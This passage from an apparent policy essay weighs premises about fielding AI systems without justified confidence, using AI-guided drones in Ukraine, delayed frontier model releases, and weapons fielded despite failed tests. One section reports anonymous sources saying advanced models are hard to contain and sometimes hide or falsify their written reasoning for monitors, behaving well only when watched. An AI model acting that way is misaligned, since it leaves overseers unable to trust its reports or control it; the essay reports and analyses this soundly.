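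Opinions at the front have varied. A pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly. But use has grown quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a small fraction of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets over three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet is an explosive drone that destroys itself in the attack and can fly more than 200 kilometres.

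Use on that scale can replace a lot of testing. Anyone who recorded the results of 10,000 attacks would know the hit rate to within about one percentage point. They would know much less about how often drones hit the wrong thing, because a drone that has lost its radio link may be unable to send back pictures of its last seconds. The software is also most in control on those flights.

The case therefore weakens the second premise, since much of the confidence probably came from combat rather than from tests before deployment. It fits the first premise better than it may seem to, because commanders don't need much confidence in a drone to prefer it to one that usually misses. That reasoning accounts for the attack's value to Ukraine but not for the danger to civilians near a target deep inside Russia, and the figure relevant to them is the harder one to measure.

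**Unreleased AI models.** In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Of the four cases, this comes closest to the argument's claim that systems are held back because their developers lack evidence. The delay was short. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold but that it would soon release the model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). At first, only trusted testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities, so OpenAI was limiting what most people could do with the model rather than showing that the full model was safe for everyone.

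The danger in that case came partly from the model's competence. A model that reliably finds security holes is useful to defenders but also dangerous if criminals use it, and testing its reliability will not remove that danger.

Doubts about control are a separate matter. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people who described debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

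The account from Mills' sources strongly supports the third premise, that present testing can't supply enough confidence. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the sources say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, a clean record in testing may show only that a model behaves well when it is being watched. The sources are anonymous, and the companies' replies were more general. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

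Both companies still use unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff used one called Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work. Anthropic said it trains many exploratory versions it never means to release, so the lack of a public launch isn't in itself evidence of a safety problem. But internal use is also a kind of deployment. Mills attributes several serious security incidents to unreleased models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If the companies need justified confidence in a model before customers can use it, they also need it before the model is used by their own engineers, who may give it access to the systems used to build its successor.

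Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that US officials asked OpenAI to spread out the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. But the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release. If developers decide to keep their best models to themselves, that 30-day period will never start, and the Pentagon's own testing will not be the cause of the delay.

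### Systems that entered service anyway

A missing approval doesn't always keep a weapon out of use. An operational test in 2002 found that an upgraded Patriot failed to meet some of its most important requirements, and the Army put off the decision to begin full production. By early 2018 that decision was at least 17 years late, the longest delay of any Army programme in the test office's draft. Yet the Army kept buying the missiles and used the system in war in 2003, when it shot down two friendly aircraft.

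Such cases greatly weaken the first premise as a description of what officials do. The unmanned autonomous systems that the Defense Science Board reviewed in 2012 had also reached the field before completing operational testing.

A quick release also does not guarantee that anyone benefits. In 2009 an operational test found that Spider was neither effective nor suitable for use by soldiers. The Army fielded 66 of the systems that year under an urgent release, and units reported using them little.
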